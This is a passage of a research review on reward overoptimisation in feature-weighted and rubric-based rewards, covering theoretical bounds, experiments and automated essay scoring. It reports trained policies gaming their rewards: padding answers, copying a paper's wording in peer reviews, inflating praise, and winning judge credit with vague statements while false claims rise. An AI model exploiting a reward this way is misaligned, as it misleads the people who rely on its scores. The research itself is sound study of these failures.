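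This bound and the first one both reach zero when $(\Delta P)^2 = (1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the limits of 0.82 and 1.34 standard deviations stay the same. Away from that point the new bound is tighter. For the summariser with a shift of 2, it allows a loss of 4.8 standard deviations instead of 7.6.

The method also produces the worst-case reward, so a designer can check how plausible it is. For the summariser with a shift of 0.82, the worst-case quality rises with the proxy reward until about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, then falls steeply. About 11 of the 500 rated summaries have a reward more than two standard deviations above the mean. In the worst case their quality would average 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, whereas it would average 1.3 above if quality rose with reward in a straight line. Anyone who plotted the ratings against the reward would notice the difference. A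 designer can therefore use the ratings to rule out many of the cases that make the guarantee so weak, but not a bend in the relationship that begins beyond the highest-scoring rated summary.

Liu and colleagues compared their max–min policies with Laidlaw and colleagues' method on versions of the same five tasks. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, and the base policy would score zero.

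| Task | True reward: base policy | True reward: occupancy penalty | True reward: max–min | Worst case: occupancy penalty | Worst case: max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chat model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

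The max–min policies had better worst cases throughout, and their true reward beat the base policy's in all five tasks. But no worst case was above zero, so the theorem didn't guarantee any of these improvements. The policies did well because the true rewards were much more favourable to them than the worst rewards consistent with the correlation. In three tasks, their extra caution also lowered their true reward below that of the policies trained with the occupancy penalty.

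### Guarantees for a known list of features

The worst case becomes less extreme if the designer knows something about true quality beyond its correlation with the proxy. Liu and colleagues also consider the case where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The worst case must then be a set of weights that are all zero or positive and that give the required correlation.

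This version suits the traffic and pandemic tasks, whose proxies are weighted sums. The traffic proxy gives speed and acceleration a weight of 1 each, and the distance between vehicles a weight of 0.1. The true traffic reward replaces speed with commuting time. The pandemic proxy gives infections a weight of 10, lockdown stage 0.1 and smoothness of changes 0.01. The true pandemic reward adds political cost, with a weight of 10.

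Policies trained this way had a positive worst case, +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic, as long as the worst-case reward used only the proxy's features. When it could use the true reward's features instead, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. In the pandemic task, the largest worst-case weight was on political cost, the feature missing from the proxy. The guarantee therefore covers only rewards built from the listed features, and a designer who has left one out won't see the problem in the worst-case weights until somebody adds it. The guarantee also fails if raters dislike padding, because it assumes that no weight is negative.

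The designer also has to choose $r$. Liu and colleagues report that there is no principled way to do this when $r$ is unknown, and their results depended heavily on the choice. In the tomato task, training with $r = 0.4$ gave a true reward of 8.24, but 0.1 gave 0.13 and 0.9 gave 0.37, both far below the base policy's 5.96. A designer with some true ratings can estimate $r$ and use the lower end of its confidence interval. For the summariser's 500 ratings, the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.60. At 0.48, the guarantee ends at a shift of 0.71 standard deviations instead of 0.82.

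### Accuracy among the best outputs

A correlation averages over all the rated outputs, but an optimised policy mostly produces outputs with high proxy scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences for training with a KL penalty.

They measure an output's true quality by the share of base-policy outputs it beats, so quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They assume that the proxy puts the outputs in a possibly different order and that its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the best policy for the proxy multiplies the probability of an output with score $u$ by $e^{u/\beta}$, then rescales. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of that output. The theorem gives the policy's average quality, which is also its win rate against the base policy:

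$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}.$$

The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so two proxies with the same $\beta$ move the policy equally far. They differ in $q(u)$, and the exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, where the divergence is 1.3 nats, the top tenth of outputs by proxy score gets 63% of the weight.

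Two artificial proxies show how misleading an overall correlation can be. The first ranks the worse half of outputs correctly and reverses the order of the better half, so it gives the top score to a merely average output. Its correlation with true quality is 0.75. The second ranks only the best tenth correctly and reverses the order of the remaining nine tenths. Its correlation is −0.46. The formula gives these win rates:

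| KL divergence (nats) | Perfect proxy | Better half reversed ($r = 0.75$) | Only the best tenth correct ($r = -0.46$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 63% | 47% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 60% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 52% | 97% |

The proxy with the good correlation helps at first, then loses nearly all of the gain. The one with the negative correlation, which wouldn't count as a proxy under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, is slightly harmful at first and almost perfect later. A designer who compares rewards by their correlation on the whole rated set would choose the first, which is the right choice for very light optimisation but the wrong one for strong optimisation.

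For simplicity, the theorem assumes that outputs of equal quality get the same proxy score. Real proxies also have random errors, which lower the win rate even when the proxy ranks outputs correctly on average. The calculation is still a reason to spend more of a rating budget on the best outputs, provided someone can find enough of them.

### Rubrics refined on strong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with *rubrics*. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. The criteria are the features in this reward, but a language model, GPT-4.1, chose their weights without fitting them to human ratings.

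Good answers are rare among a weak model's outputs, so the researchers took them from stronger models. They showed GPT-4.1 two answers to the same prompt and asked it to revise the rubric to capture the differences. For one medical prompt, two strong answers had tied under the original rubric. GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of the answers met.

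They then trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on each set of rubrics. GPT-4.1 judged the results against a stronger version of the same model. On medical prompts the win rates were:

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Win rate | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Revised on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
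| Revised on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Revised on four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Revised on four pairs of excellent answers from varied models | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The accuracy columns show how often the rubrics picked the same answer of a pair as the judge, in a separate test on 1,000 training prompts. Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties count as errors. Comparing excellent answers instead of good ones raised accuracy on strong answers but lowered it slightly on weak ones, and the trained model improved. Accuracy on strong answers doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because the rubrics in the last row were slightly less accurate on those answers than the rubrics in the row above but still produced the better model.

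In longer training runs, models trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on rubrics revised with four varied pairs declined much later. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which may have inflated the win rates. But scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, also rose, from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

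### The KL budget that the ratings can support

The number of ratings also limits how far optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study this with a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. People compare $M$ pairs of responses. Each response is relevant to a new prompt with probability $p$, and the policy must choose among the relevant ones. If the policy may move at most $K$ nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards, its expected gain is at most

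$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the most that a policy can gain from a given KL divergence, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The other part comes from the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others. On average, the best of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so even a perfect ranking of the compared responses can't yield much more than that.

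Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1 + 2pM)$, further movement can't raise this limit, and a policy that keeps optimising risks exploiting errors in the proxy. The limit holds for every way of learning from the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also show that a designer can come close to it by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair, which supports a budget of roughly $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$. Random errors in people's choices change the constants but not the dependence on $M$.

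With 500 comparisons, all of them relevant ($p = 1$), the justified budget is between about 3.5 and 6.9 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.7 nats to the upper figure, so doubling the upper figure takes about half a million comparisons. The 64,832 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues would support at most 11.8 nats, which is less than the KL divergence their final policies reached. But those policies came from reinforcement learning, which typically uses KL divergence less efficiently than this calculation assumes.

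To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. The term $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain and fitted better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. By this rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

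These proxies were neural networks, and the theory behind the formula treats each response's reward as unrelated to the others. A feature-weighted reward instead assumes that a few weights learned from some summaries apply to all of them. If that were exactly true, 500 ratings would determine the summariser's three weights well enough to justify far more than 7 nats of optimisation. The logarithmic budget is more cautious if the designer doubts that the weights still hold for summaries unlike the rated ones.

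## Experiments that fit weights and then optimise

To test whether fitted weights still predict true quality after optimisation, an experimenter has to measure that quality repeatedly as the policy moves away from the base policy. Paying people for that many ratings is expensive, so most experiments use a second reward model or a language model as the judge.

### A large reward model in place of human raters

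Gao and colleagues developed the method in 2022, using models that are small by current standards. Their *gold* model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout.

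Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they found that these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The gold score returns to the base policy's level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak under best-of-n, and about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

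The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$. If only the regressional effect were present, the gold score would also rise in a straight line, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to the regressional effect, and $\beta$, which bends the gold score's curve downwards, mostly to the extremal effect.

The earlier example of a bending relation has exactly the best-of-n shape. A policy that lengthens its summaries by $z$ standard deviations moves $z^2/2$ nats, so $z = \sqrt{2}\,d$, and quality changes by

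$$z - 0.1z^2 = d(1.41 - 0.2d).$$

A slight bend in the relation between proxy and quality is therefore enough to produce such a curve. But other causes, such as errors that depend on quality, could produce a similar curve, so the good fit doesn't prove that this interpretation of $\beta$ is right.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so on this reading a larger proxy reduced the extremal effect but not the regressional one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same ones four times didn't.

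A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model and the proxies had the same architecture and similar training, so they may share errors that people would notice. The labels also contained no random error, unlike human ratings. For both reasons, a proxy fitted to real ratings could go wrong earlier than in these curves. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want.

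### Fourteen fitted weights and best-of-n

Go and colleagues used the same method to compare their feature-weighted reward with an ordinary neural reward model. They took 20,000 human choices from each of two datasets, one with choices between a chat assistant's answers and the other with choices between answers people had written in online forums. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 10 on each of the 13 prompted features. The researchers tried both GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters, for this scoring. They also fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL on the same choices to get the ordinary reward model. The base policy was a smaller Flan-T5, which generated 256 responses to each of 100 prompts.

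Their first test measured the winner's curse in the weights. They split the data in half and fitted one reward to each half, so the two rewards differed only in the choices they had learned from. They then picked the best of $n$ responses by the first reward and scored it with the second. With ordinary reward models, the gap between the two scores grew quickly as $n$ rose. With the 14-weight rewards, it stayed much smaller, even at best-of-256. About 500 choices were enough for the two 14-weight rewards to agree.

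For the second test, they used existing reward models trained on larger datasets as gold models. They relabelled the data with these models, fitted each kind of reward to the new labels, and tracked the gold score as $n$ rose. The average proxy score always rises with $n$, so its rank correlation with the average gold score measures how steadily the gold score rises. A third test used rewards fitted to the human choices. Claude 2 compared the response that the reward scored highest out of 16 with a random one from the same 16, and the win rate is how often it preferred the highest-scoring response.

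| Reward | Rank correlation, chat | Rank correlation, forum | Win rate, chat | Win rate, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features marked by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features marked by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The ordinary model's 0.057 on the forum data means that the gold score barely tended to rise as selection became stronger. The GPT-3.5 row is not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers could afford to run that version only up to best-of-16, where overoptimisation has hardly begun. Its win rates also come from a single trial. The difference between the two rewards built on Flan-T5 is convincing on the chat data, where the standard errors are about 3 points, but well within the margin of error on the forum data.

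Claude 2, rather than people, judged the selected responses. Its prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria. All four have close counterparts among the 13 features, which probably favoured the feature-weighted rewards.

The optimisation was also light. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the original policy and best-of-16 only 1.8, and the researchers did not train a policy on any of the rewards. Both versions of the reward gave length in tokens a positive weight, 0.101 with GPT-3.5's scores and 0.075 with Flan-T5's. Another feature scores whether a response avoids being too long, but that score cannot exceed 10, while length can keep growing. Reinforcement learning could exploit the reward for length much more than best-of-n.

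### Few weights or good features?

A reward with 14 weights has little room to fit noise. Its features also come from a language model that already encodes a good deal about what makes an answer helpful. Either fact could explain the result.

Go and colleagues repeated best-of-16 on the chat data with fewer features, all scored by Flan-T5, starting with helpfulness alone. A reward with one feature needs no fitting, because any positive weight gives the same ranking.

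| Number of features | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness) | 70.7% |
| 3 | 71.5% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 10 | 73.5% |
| 14 | 74.2% |

Using helpfulness as the only feature beat the ordinary reward model by 12 points in win rate. Adding the other 13 features and fitting the weights gained another 3.5 points, about one standard error. Most of the advantage in win rate therefore came from having a language model rate helpfulness. The small number of weights is a better explanation for the result of the first test, where rewards fitted to different halves of the data agreed.

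Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small for the ordinary reward model, so the result of the comparison might have been different with more data. One of the gold models, an ordinary reward model with much more training data, reached a win rate of 82.9% on the chat prompts.

The fitted weights were a poor guide to which features mattered. In the Flan-T5 version, helpfulness had a weight of 0.037, the ninth largest, although helpfulness alone did nearly as well as all 14 features together. Most of the features correlate positively with one another, so the fit could put weight on other features instead. The weight on readability changed sign, from +0.184 with GPT-3.5's marks to −0.120 with Flan-T5's.

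*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with features found automatically. A language model proposed short descriptions of the texts, and a program kept those that most helped another model predict the texts' wording. GPT-4 then scored the responses on these features, and the researchers fitted the weights as before. GPT-4 Turbo judged the selected responses. Accuracy here is the share of held-out human choices that the reward predicts correctly.

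| Features | Accuracy, chat | Win rate, chat | Accuracy, forum | Win rate, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55.0% |
| Go and colleagues' 14 | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |

On both datasets, adding features made the reward better at predicting human choices but not at selecting responses. On the forum data, the reward with 50 features selected clearly worse responses than the reward with 14, so a designer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the worse one.

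Bravansky and colleagues suggest that on the forum data, rewards with more features fitted noise, but this can't be the whole explanation because accuracy on held-out choices went up. The drop may also have occurred because the weights were fitted to forum answers written by people, then used to choose among responses written by Flan-T5. On the chat data, which contains machine-written answers, the win rate fell by only 3 points, and that could be chance.

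### Peer reviews that overlap with the paper

Taechoyotin and Acuna fitted reward weights to human choices and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise the weighted reward. Their system, REMOR, writes peer reviews of scientific papers. Eight of the reward's nine features each measure the share of a review's sentences that do one thing, such as criticise, praise or suggest a solution. The ninth is METEOR, which here measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the paper's.

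People had compared pairs of reviews, some by humans and some by AI systems, and chosen the better one or declared a tie. From these choices came the following weights, scaled to add up to 9:

- overlap with the paper: 8.67;
- suggestions and solutions: 0.16;
- importance and relevance: 0.11;
- each of the other six features, including criticism: 0.01.

The researchers tested the fit on 130 samples, about 14 per feature, just short of the 15 to 20 Dawes recommended. The fit predicted the choices moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect.

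Some of the imbalance comes from the features' different scales. The overlap score averages 0.026 for human reviews, while most of the sentence shares are between 0.1 and 0.6, so overlap needs a large weight to have any influence. In a variant of the fit that the paper labels as scaled, overlap had about 7 times the weight of suggestions instead of 54 times. The researchers didn't use that variant because it predicted the choices less well.

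They then trained two policies from the same model, which had already learned to imitate good human reviews. One policy used the fitted weights and the other gave all nine features equal weight. The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the policy write several outputs for the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. These are the averages over 5,500 papers:

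| | Human reviews | Model before reinforcement learning | Trained on fitted weights | Trained on equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the paper | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| Sentences with criticism | 21% | 23% | 17% | 31% |
| Sentences with praise | 13% | 26% | 33% | 61% |
| Sentences with suggestions | 18% | 23% | 38% | 55% |
| Reward with fitted weights | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
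| Reward with equal weights | 1.65 | 2.35 | 2.61 | 3.88 |

The policy with fitted weights nearly tripled its overlap with the paper, and about four fifths of its reward came from overlap. Taechoyotin and Acuna read samples from both policies and judged the equally weighted policy better. They found the fitted policy's reviews "too long and redundant" and hard to understand as a whole. They attribute this to the excessive weight on overlap, noting that a review could get a perfect overlap score only by being long enough to contain everything in the paper.

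One plausible reason the fit favoured overlap so strongly is that overlap indicated which system had written a review. On a separate set of papers, two elaborate systems in which several AI agents work together had overlap scores of 0.050 and 0.067, while two simpler systems had 0.009 and 0.022. People tend to prefer the elaborate systems' reviews. If they do so because those systems read the paper more thoroughly, the fit would still give weight to overlap, and a policy could raise its reward by copying the paper's wording without reading more thoroughly. This would be the causal form of Goodhart's law. The extremal effect may also have contributed, because on the same papers the policy with fitted weights reached an overlap of 0.152, more than twice the average of any other system.

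The equally weighted policy also shows signs of exploiting its reward. The researchers wanted to correct AI reviewers' tendency to praise too much, yet 61% of this policy's sentences contain praise, compared with 13% in human reviews. Its average sentence counts towards 3.8 of the eight sentence features, compared with 1.6 for human reviewers. Since each feature is the share of sentences that count towards it, a review can score higher by making each sentence count towards more features.

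No independent raters compared the trained policies' reviews. The paper's main result, that both policies get more than twice the average reward of human reviews, therefore shows only that training raised the reward. Taechoyotin and Acuna say that experts should confirm their findings in a blind comparison.

### Story feedback that people rated after training

In Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, people did rate the trained policies' outputs. The task is to give a writer feedback on a short story. The reward is the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

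- *priority*: whether the feedback addresses the story's biggest problem;
- *specificity*: whether it is about this particular story;
- *actionability*: whether following it would improve the story.

A small neural network computes each score. The researchers fitted the three networks to human ratings from a collection of 1,920 pieces of feedback, and the networks' predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.54, 0.87 and 0.65 respectively. They chose equal weights for the three scores instead of fitting the weights to the ratings.

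They trained several policies with GRPO. Five people with experience in writing or editing then rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. The feedback came in equal numbers from an untrained Gemma model, a Gemma policy trained on all three scores, a Gemma policy trained on actionability alone, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the three Gemma versions, the table compares these ratings with the networks' scores, averaged over three collections of stories.

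| | Priority: network | Priority: people | Actionability: network | Actionability: people | Overall: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.67 | 4.23 | 0.76 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Trained on all three | 0.87 | 4.24 | 0.86 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Trained on actionability | 0.83 | 4.45 | 0.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Training on all three scores improved the feedback overall, but the third of the reward that came from priority did little good. The network's priority score rose from 0.67 to 0.87, while people's ratings of priority hardly changed. Those ratings could have been higher, since the policy trained on actionability alone reached 4.45, even though the network gave it a lower priority score. Priority was also the score that had correlated least with human ratings before training. The regressional effect would explain a small improvement, but the lack of any improvement suggests that the network's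 priority score no longer reflected what people meant by priority. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the five raters agreed only modestly with one another and were not the people whose ratings the network had learned from.

Fitting the weights might not have solved this. In the new ratings, people's marks for priority had a Kendall correlation of 0.45 with their overall rating, second only to actionability at 0.56, so a designer who relied on these correlations would give priority a large weight. People do seem to value priority, but that doesn't make the network's priority score safe to optimise.

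Stahl and colleagues also checked their scoring networks against the new ratings and report a correlation of 0.43 with overall constructiveness. They had no earlier figure to compare this with, because the original raters gave no overall rating. Half of the 600 texts came from policies trained to score well, so range restriction would have lowered the correlation in any case.

They tested more policies with a panel of language models as judges. With one of two prompts, training a Llama model raised the average reward on all three collections of stories, but the judges ranked its feedback lower on all three. For the other five combinations of model and prompt, both the reward and the judges' rankings improved.

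### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Many recent systems use rubrics like those that Zhang and colleagues refined, where a language model decides which of a prompt's weighted criteria an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics from an automated collection, and nobody fitted their weights to ratings. The experiment is still informative about weighted rewards because it separates the judge's mistakes about whether an answer meets a criterion from failures caused by criteria that leave out something important.

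They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. In some runs GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, judged the answers against the criteria during training, and in others the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did. A panel of three leading models judged the same answers against the same criteria, but only for evaluation.

On the untrained model's answers to medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria. During training, the reward it gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly counted as met. All three panel members rejected 39% of this new credit, by weight, at first and 65% by the end. Some of this increase would occur even if the policy weren't learning to exploit the judge, because random errors make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. But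 the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, also fell after step 200. With the stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score did not fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric. This difference should shrink as training teaches the policy what the rubric asks for. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's reward was not a useful warning sign because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

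The better judge didn't solve the second problem. The researchers compared answers from before and after training on the medical questions with the stronger judge. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training changed the ratings as follows:

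| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The weights probably explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carry 90.2% of the total weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share for criteria on errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers to medical questions became 2.8 times as long, and the number of false claims rose. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than foreseeing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which optimising a proxy comes at the expense of whatever the proxy leaves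 out.

Across all prompts, answers that met more of the rubric did not contain more false claims, and if anything contained fewer, because hard questions lead to both low rubric scores and many errors. But when the researchers followed the same prompt through training, false claims rose with the rubric score. A policy can change its answer to a question but not how hard the question is, so the relation within a prompt matters for optimisation, rather than the correlation across prompts.

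The judges who worked without a rubric were told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. On single criteria, the panel had agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another, but that check did not cover overall preferences. Each configuration was trained only once, and nobody retrained a model with different weights to confirm that the imbalance was the cause.

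### Credit for content that isn't there

A reward can rise while the policy gets worse at meeting the reward's criteria. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench conversations, using criteria and weights that physicians had written. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell on test conversations. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's score levelled off instead. Both studies ran each configuration only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

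Fan and Yoon noticed that judges often gave credit for things an answer didn't contain. The researchers call this *vacuous credit*. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

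To test how much credit depends on content, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two versions of each answer. It removed everything the criterion required from one, and only general statements unrelated to the criterion from the other. The training judges then marked both versions. The table shows how often an answer kept its credit.

| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
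|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Both judges still gave most of the original credit after the content that was supposed to have earned it was removed. Some of these answers may never have contained the required content, in which case they didn't deserve the original credit either. GPT-5.5 may also have left some of the content in place, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

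A single mistaken award can reverse the effect of GRPO training on an answer. Suppose four answers to the same prompt score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Their average is 0.5, so training makes the first answer more probable. If 0.2 of its score was mistakenly awarded for a vague statement, its correct score is 0.4 and the correct average is 0.45. Training should then make the first answer less probable and the two that scored 0.5 more probable. If judges often make this mistake, the policy will learn to make vague statements.

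For a feature-weighted reward, the equivalent fault is in how a prompted model scores a feature, and better weights can't fix it. In the summariser example, a coverage judge might give credit for a point the summary only hints at. Such errors may be rare in the rated set but common after training, so a weight of 0.39 that was right for the feature at the start may be much too high by the end.

### What would separate the two effects

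A gold model or a panel can judge any number of outputs by a constant standard, so researchers can trace how quality changes over a whole training run. But it can't reveal a fault that it shares with the proxy, which is a particular concern when language models both score the features and judge the results.

These experiments also give little evidence about how much of the lost quality is regressional and how much is extremal. Gao and colleagues inferred the split from the shape of a curve. A more direct experiment would train a policy on fitted weights and repeat the earlier check at several KL divergences, each time comparing about 50 new ratings with the fitted line's forecast. Five such checks would take 250 ratings, half as many as the summariser's designer needed to fit the weights.

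## Evidence from systems in use: essay scoring and machine translation

People were optimising for feature-weighted scores long before language models. Students write essays for tests graded partly by computer, and engineers have tuned translation systems to automatic metrics. Both fields also used human judges, so there is evidence of how well the scores agreed with human judgements once people tried to raise the scores.

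### How e-rater grades an essay

Ellis Page introduced computer grading of essays in 1966 and built a system called Project Essay Grade (PEG). He separated what a grader cares about, such as diction, from measurable stand-ins, such as the share of uncommon words. PEG weights the stand-ins by regression on human grades. *Automatic essay scoring system*, a patent for a later system, cites a 1995 result in which scores from surface features had a correlation of up to 0.78 with a single human grader's scores. One of those features was the fourth root of the essay's length. Taking the root reduces the gain from padding as the essay grows, so going from 500 to 750 words adds a third less to the feature's value than going from 250 to 500.

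The best-documented system is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. It has helped grade the TOEFL, a test for learners of English, and since 2008 the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The first version chose from more than 60 features. Version 2, which Attali and Burstein describe in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006), has only ten. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Another four measure organisation, development, rarity of vocabulary and word length, and the last two compare the essay's words with those in other essays on the same question. The score is a weighted average of the standardised features, rescaled to match human grades.

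Organisation and development generally got the largest weights, while the two features that depend on the question averaged 15% of the total. Organisation measures how much of a five-paragraph essay is missing, so a fourth main point does not raise it. Development is the average length of the essay's parts and has no such limit. Length also affects the error rates, because the program avoids taking the logarithm of zero by adding one error to every count before dividing by the number of words. A faultless 600-word essay therefore gets half the error rate of a faultless 300-word one.

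Like Dawes, Attali and Burstein found that weights fixed in advance did about as well as fitted ones. They also scaled e-rater's scores to have the same spread as a human grader's, deliberately undoing the way regression pulls predicted scores toward the average. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.79, essays that e-rater places two standard deviations above the mean would average only about 1.6 above it by human grading.

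Agreement with human graders was high. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a collection of ETS's own studies, give these correlations with a first human grader, on essays left out of the fit:

| Task | Second human grader | e-rater without content features | e-rater with content features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE, analysing an argument | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
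| GRE, discussing an issue | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| TOEFL, giving an opinion | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

On two of the three tasks, e-rater predicted a grader's marks better than another grader did. This is possible because a second grader's marks contain random error and a formula's don't. Attali and Burstein warn against reading much into such figures, because a program that scores essays by length alone agrees with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with one another, and they consider such a program clearly invalid.

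Comparing the scores with writing done outside the test is a stricter check. In one of the ETS studies, about 1,700 students also handed in coursework, which trained raters graded. Those grades correlated at 0.38 with the test score from two human graders, at 0.31 with the score from one, and at 0.24 with the score from an early e-rater. That version gave few very high or very low scores, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, e-rater was already missing some of what human graders notice, and no one had yet tried to exploit it.

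### Essays written to fool the program

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), a study by Powers, Burstein and colleagues that Wendler and Bridgeman recount, 27 people, including linguists, students and ETS's own assessment specialists, read a description of e-rater's methods and the cue words it looked for. For each question, they were asked to write one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers who didn't know the writers' intentions graded the resulting 63 essays.

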